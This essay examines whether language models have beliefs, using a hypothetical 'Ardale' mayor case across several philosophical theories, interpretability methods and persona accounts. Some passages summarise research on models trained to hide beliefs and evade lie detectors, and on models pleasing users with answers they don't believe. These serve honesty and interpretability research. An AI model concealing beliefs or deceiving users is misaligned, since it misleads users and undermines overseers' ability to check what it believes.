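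In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then in the same reply counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. He concluded that models at the time lacked beliefs* about many such matters, although they arguably had one about the capital of France.

He also recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose. In the Ardale case, a clerk who has a list of names and wants to check each one can reasonably say that the model believes* Venn is the mayor, but someone who needs a name to put on an envelope can't rely on that description.

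### Interpretivism

Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains its behaviour. An interpreter has to attribute both together, because different beliefs can lead to the same action if the desires differ too. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed this approach in the 1970s under the name "radical interpretation", and Daniel Dennett later defended a related view. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, while Lewis's knows all the physical facts about the subject and has to work out what the subject believes, wants and means.

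One interpretation of the Ardale model is that it wants to answer correctly, believes that Venn is the mayor, and slips when it says "Tom Pell". But it makes the same slip every time. Another interpretation is that it believes Pell is the mayor and said "Yes" about Venn to please the person asking. That doesn't easily explain the third answer, since "What office does Ruth Venn hold?" mentions neither mayors nor Ardale. Interpretivists also consider everything a system does, so three short answers are very little evidence by their standards.

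Interpretivists use different versions of a principle of charity to choose between interpretations. Davidson starts by assuming that the subject is mostly right. If Venn really is the mayor, this gives some reason to attribute that belief to the model. Lewis would also attribute the mistakes that we would have made with the subject's evidence and training, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. If almost all of the model's training text dates from before Venn took office, Lewis's version gives some reason to expect the model to believe that Pell is the mayor.

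Goldstein and Levinstein think instability across prompts may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies that deserve more work. Each session might involve a different agent, or the model might have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. If the goal is to please the user, the answers should vary with what the user seems to want. Nothing in "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" suggests that the user hopes to hear Pell's name, so a wish to please is a poor explanation of that answer.

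Interpretivists also need behaviour rich enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein think that text can be enough, since a person whose whole life took place in writing could still have beliefs. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, so it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the state of the code. But users set these agents' goals, and a new session normally starts without memories of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that training produces a patchwork of shallow tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. They conclude that the question is still open for interpretivists, and that representationalists have an easier time because researchers can inspect a model's internal states so thoroughly.

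### Functionalism

Functionalists identify a belief by its causes and effects. A belief that Venn is the mayor normally results from evidence that she is, and it combines with other beliefs to produce conclusions and with goals to produce actions. Any state with this role counts as that belief, whether or not it resembles a sentence in an internal language. But because the role belongs to a state, many functionalists care whether the "Yes" and the answer about Venn's office have the same cause, while dispositionalists need not.

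Beliefs sometimes fail to have their usual effects because something interferes. For a functionalist, whether the state in the Ardale case counts as a belief therefore depends on why the model answers the open question wrongly. If the model retrieves "Ruth Venn" but a stronger tendency to write "Tom Pell" overrides it at the last step, the state does most of what a belief does. If nothing in the model leads from the office to Venn's name, the state lacks an important part of a belief's role.

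Whether a state is a belief also depends on what causes it. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that someone who has a belief ought to change it when she gets strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what she can't. It follows that a state that can't respond to evidence isn't a belief. This seems to rule out beliefs in language models, whose weights stay the same during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does respond to evidence in its prompt, so Helton's argument leaves room for occurrent beliefs in the activations even if it rules out dispositional ones in the weights. A researcher could tell the Ardale model that Venn resigned yesterday and ask again whether she is the mayor. If it said "No", but said "Yes" in the next conversation, only its state during the first conversation would have passed Helton's test.

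### Where the verdicts differ

The theories are easiest to compare on cases where the researcher already knows how the model works. Each column of the table describes one such case, and each cell shows whether, under a given theory, the model believes that Ruth Venn is the mayor.

| Theory | The Ardale answers, with one stored state behind everything that favours Venn | The Ardale answers, with a separate habit behind each | Every answer favours Venn, with a separate habit behind each |
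|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Yes, if a failure of retrieval explains "Tom Pell" | No | No |
| Dispositionalism | In between | In between | Yes, or at least belief* |
| Interpretivism | Yes, if "Tom Pell" looks like a slip | The same for Davidson, possibly no for Lewis | Yes |
| Functionalism | Largely | No | Only if the role can belong to the whole system |

The first two cases involve the same answers, so theories based only on behaviour can't distinguish them. Theorists would disagree most about the right-hand column, and more experiments on the model wouldn't settle the disagreement. In that column, the model would pass any behavioural test about the mayor, but an intervention that changed one answer would leave the others unchanged. A representationalist would say that the model has no belief about the mayor, while a dispositionalist would say that the researcher has only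 discovered an unusual way of having one.

### Shanahan's scepticism and the reply

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) doubts that we should apply any of these theories to a simple chatbot. He distinguishes the bare language model from the larger system that manages a conversation. The bare model only estimates which words are likely to come next. It may have learned that the name "Burundi" often follows a mention of Rwanda's southern neighbour, but Shanahan argues that this is knowledge about words rather than about where countries are. The bare model may contain the fact, but an encyclopedia does too, and we don't say that an encyclopedia literally believes its entries.

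Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. He argues that a simple question-answering system does not, because it cannot check its words against the world or settle a disagreement with other speakers. He does not object to saying a chatbot "knows" something if everyone understands this as shorthand, as when people say their phone thinks they are in the car park.

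Herrmann and Levinstein reply to the argument about prediction that a training objective doesn't determine how a system meets it. Training on text about Ardale might produce a record of who is mayor or only a loose collection of word associations. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text. For example, some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook.

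This reply doesn't address Shanahan's point about checking. Goldstein and Levinstein have other answers to that point. For example, they argue that a capable model can form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Shanahan's point also applies much less to newer systems that can process images, control robots or look up the mayor of Ardale on the web.

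### Chalmers and the thought log

Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability aims to explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as taking something to be true or having it as a goal. He allows "generalized" attitudes that need not be mental, so that the programme can make progress without first deciding whether AI systems have minds. For example, a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it believes or wants anything.

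The programme's main challenge is to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In one of Chalmers's examples, a chess program's log might include the goal of winning the game, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and the goal of making that move. For Ardale, a log might record "Judge: Tom Pell is the mayor" in one conversation and "Judge: Ruth Venn is the mayor" in the other two. Chalmers suggests treating cases like this, where the verdict depends on the prompt, as different judgments at different times without a stable belief. He compares them to Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

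Existing methods can't produce such a log. Probes and causal tracing test for propositions researchers have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder, which redescribes a model's activations as a short list of active features, can reveal features nobody was looking for. The largest one Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had 34 million possible features, of which about 100 were active at a time. But most of the features researchers could interpret seemed to represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions.

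Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that partly solves this problem. They trained probes to pick out names and countries, and another to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the probes could produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, but it is incomplete and sometimes gives the wrong reasons for an answer.

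### Looking inside or watching what the model does

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer internal evidence partly because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs depend on rewards. An experimenter can let someone choose between a bet that pays a dollar if one claim is true and a bet that pays a dollar if another is, and see which she takes. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They also thought in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, while researchers had nearly perfect access to the numbers inside the models.

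Friedman and Duede argue that this access is less useful than it looks, because internal methods can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as a good enough basis for action without necessarily believing it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Like a belief, an accepted proposition guides what someone says, fits with other things she accepts and turns up across many subjects. An internal state could therefore satisfy most of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements without being a belief.

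Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. In the Ardale case, a researcher could ask whether Venn is the mayor for a pub quiz, and again for a legal notice that will be void if it names the wrong person. If the model said "Yes" for the quiz but not for the notice, with no new evidence about Ardale, it had probably only accepted that Venn was the mayor. Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary many conditions, including the model's training and standing instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools available to it, and how much of the conversation it can see.

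They borrow their main comparison from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields that help them locate objects in the dark. Researchers first studied the fish's nervous systems by applying signals to the whole body. They learned from watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. When they then applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

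Recent tests of lie detectors support the charge of fragility. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide a belief and confirmed that they held it by reading their written reasoning and testing them on further tasks. Of the four detectors tested, two used probes on activations, one used output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would score 0.5). Part of the judge's success came from how Cooney chose the models, because the selection favoured beliefs visible in the reasoning.

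Friedman and Duede seem right that researchers need varied behavioural tests to find out what an internal signal means. Cooney needed other evidence of what the models believed to show that the probes had failed. Coding agents have also weakened the claim that models do too little for researchers to interpret their behaviour. But behavioural tests can't distinguish a sincere model from one that always keeps up a pretence. The disagreement between the two papers is also narrower than their titles suggest. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to guide the model's output, which researchers can establish only by observing that output. Friedman and Duede want to combine behavioural tests with internal methods.

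### Whether there is one list to recover

A thought log presupposes that there is a fact about which attitudes belong in it. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, uses an argument from W. V. Quine and Davidson to question this. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all of a system's behavior equally well, even if we assume the system is rational. If so, what goes into the log depends partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints.

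Much of the uncertainty about Ardale is different, because researchers could resolve it by asking the model more questions. Someone who thinks the model believes in Pell and wants to please will expect it to disown Venn when the user seems to prefer Pell, whereas someone who thinks it believes in Venn and slips will not.

True indeterminacy would remain after every possible question. A perverse interpreter could say that the model believes Pell is the mayor and wants to give a false answer exactly when a question contains Venn's name. This interpretation fits all three answers, and the interpreter could make it fit any others by adjusting the desires. Davidson would reject it because it makes the model needlessly irrational. A follower of Lewis can also object that nothing inside the model corresponds to such a strange desire, and researchers are much better placed to check this in a language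 model than in a person.

Internal evidence only partly solves the problem. The state behind the "Yes" might represent that Venn is the mayor, or that texts about Ardale describe her as the mayor. In training, the two almost always occur together. To separate them, a researcher could tell the model that the local newspaper has been printing false reports about who holds the office. If the state represents who is mayor, the model should become less confident about Venn, while still saying that the newspaper calls her the mayor. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on how a system uses a state often leave the state's content indeterminate, which is one reason many philosophers now also consider what information the state carries.

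If two lists of attitudes made all the same predictions, choosing between them might matter no more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, unless one list made an answer an error and the other made it a lie. On the perverse interpretation, the model deceives anyone who asks about Venn, whereas on the ordinary one it tells them what it thinks. Researchers should therefore check that no equally good interpretation makes a model honest before accusing it of lying based on a thought log.

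### Whose belief it is

All of these theories assume that someone has identified the believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model that may be spread over several machines, and the thread of a single conversation, which is the one Chalmers chooses.

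This choice removes the contradiction from the Ardale example. The conversation that began with "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" has the belief that Pell is mayor, and the other two have the belief that Venn is, so no single conversation has contradictory beliefs.

Dividing the model in this way works best when conversations differ in more than the question. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next. We can reasonably say that the chess player wants to win and has no interest in poetry, because its prompt gave it that goal. But the Ardale conversations all gave the model the same evidence about the town. We would still have to explain why believers with the same weights and information disagree, and the explanation would probably be the same as for a single believer, such as a failure to retrieve Venn's name. A researcher can also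 test the idea by asking all the questions in one conversation. If the model still answered "Tom Pell" and then "Yes" about Venn, both beliefs would have to belong to the same thread.

A portrayed character is another possible believer. Suppose a prompt asks the model to play a supporter of Pell who refuses to accept that Venn won the election. The character believes that Pell is the mayor, while the network may carry the information that Venn is. These are two different believers, so there is no contradiction. Keeling and Street (2026) examine whether such characters really have mental states, in response to Jonathan Birch, who argues that a character is only a projection in the user's mind, partly because several models may take turns producing its words in one conversation. How much the switching between models matters depends on the theory of belief. A dispositionalist could accept a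 believer spread over several models if its behaviour was coherent, while a representationalist would want to know where the character's beliefs are stored.

Sturgeon and colleagues describe a proposal, the "persona selection model", that a language model is always inferring which persona fits the context, because it learned to predict text by taking on the writer's point of view. On this view, even ordinary helpful answers come from a character, so the difference between model and character is routine.

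Probes can't yet reliably distinguish a model's beliefs from those of a persona it adopts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas whose views contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or match the persona's views. Many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona.

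The original Ardale questions didn't ask the model to play a character. If a character gave the answers, it was presumably the same default assistant in all three conversations. That assistant named Pell as mayor in one conversation and agreed that Venn was mayor in another, so treating the character as the believer brings the contradiction back.
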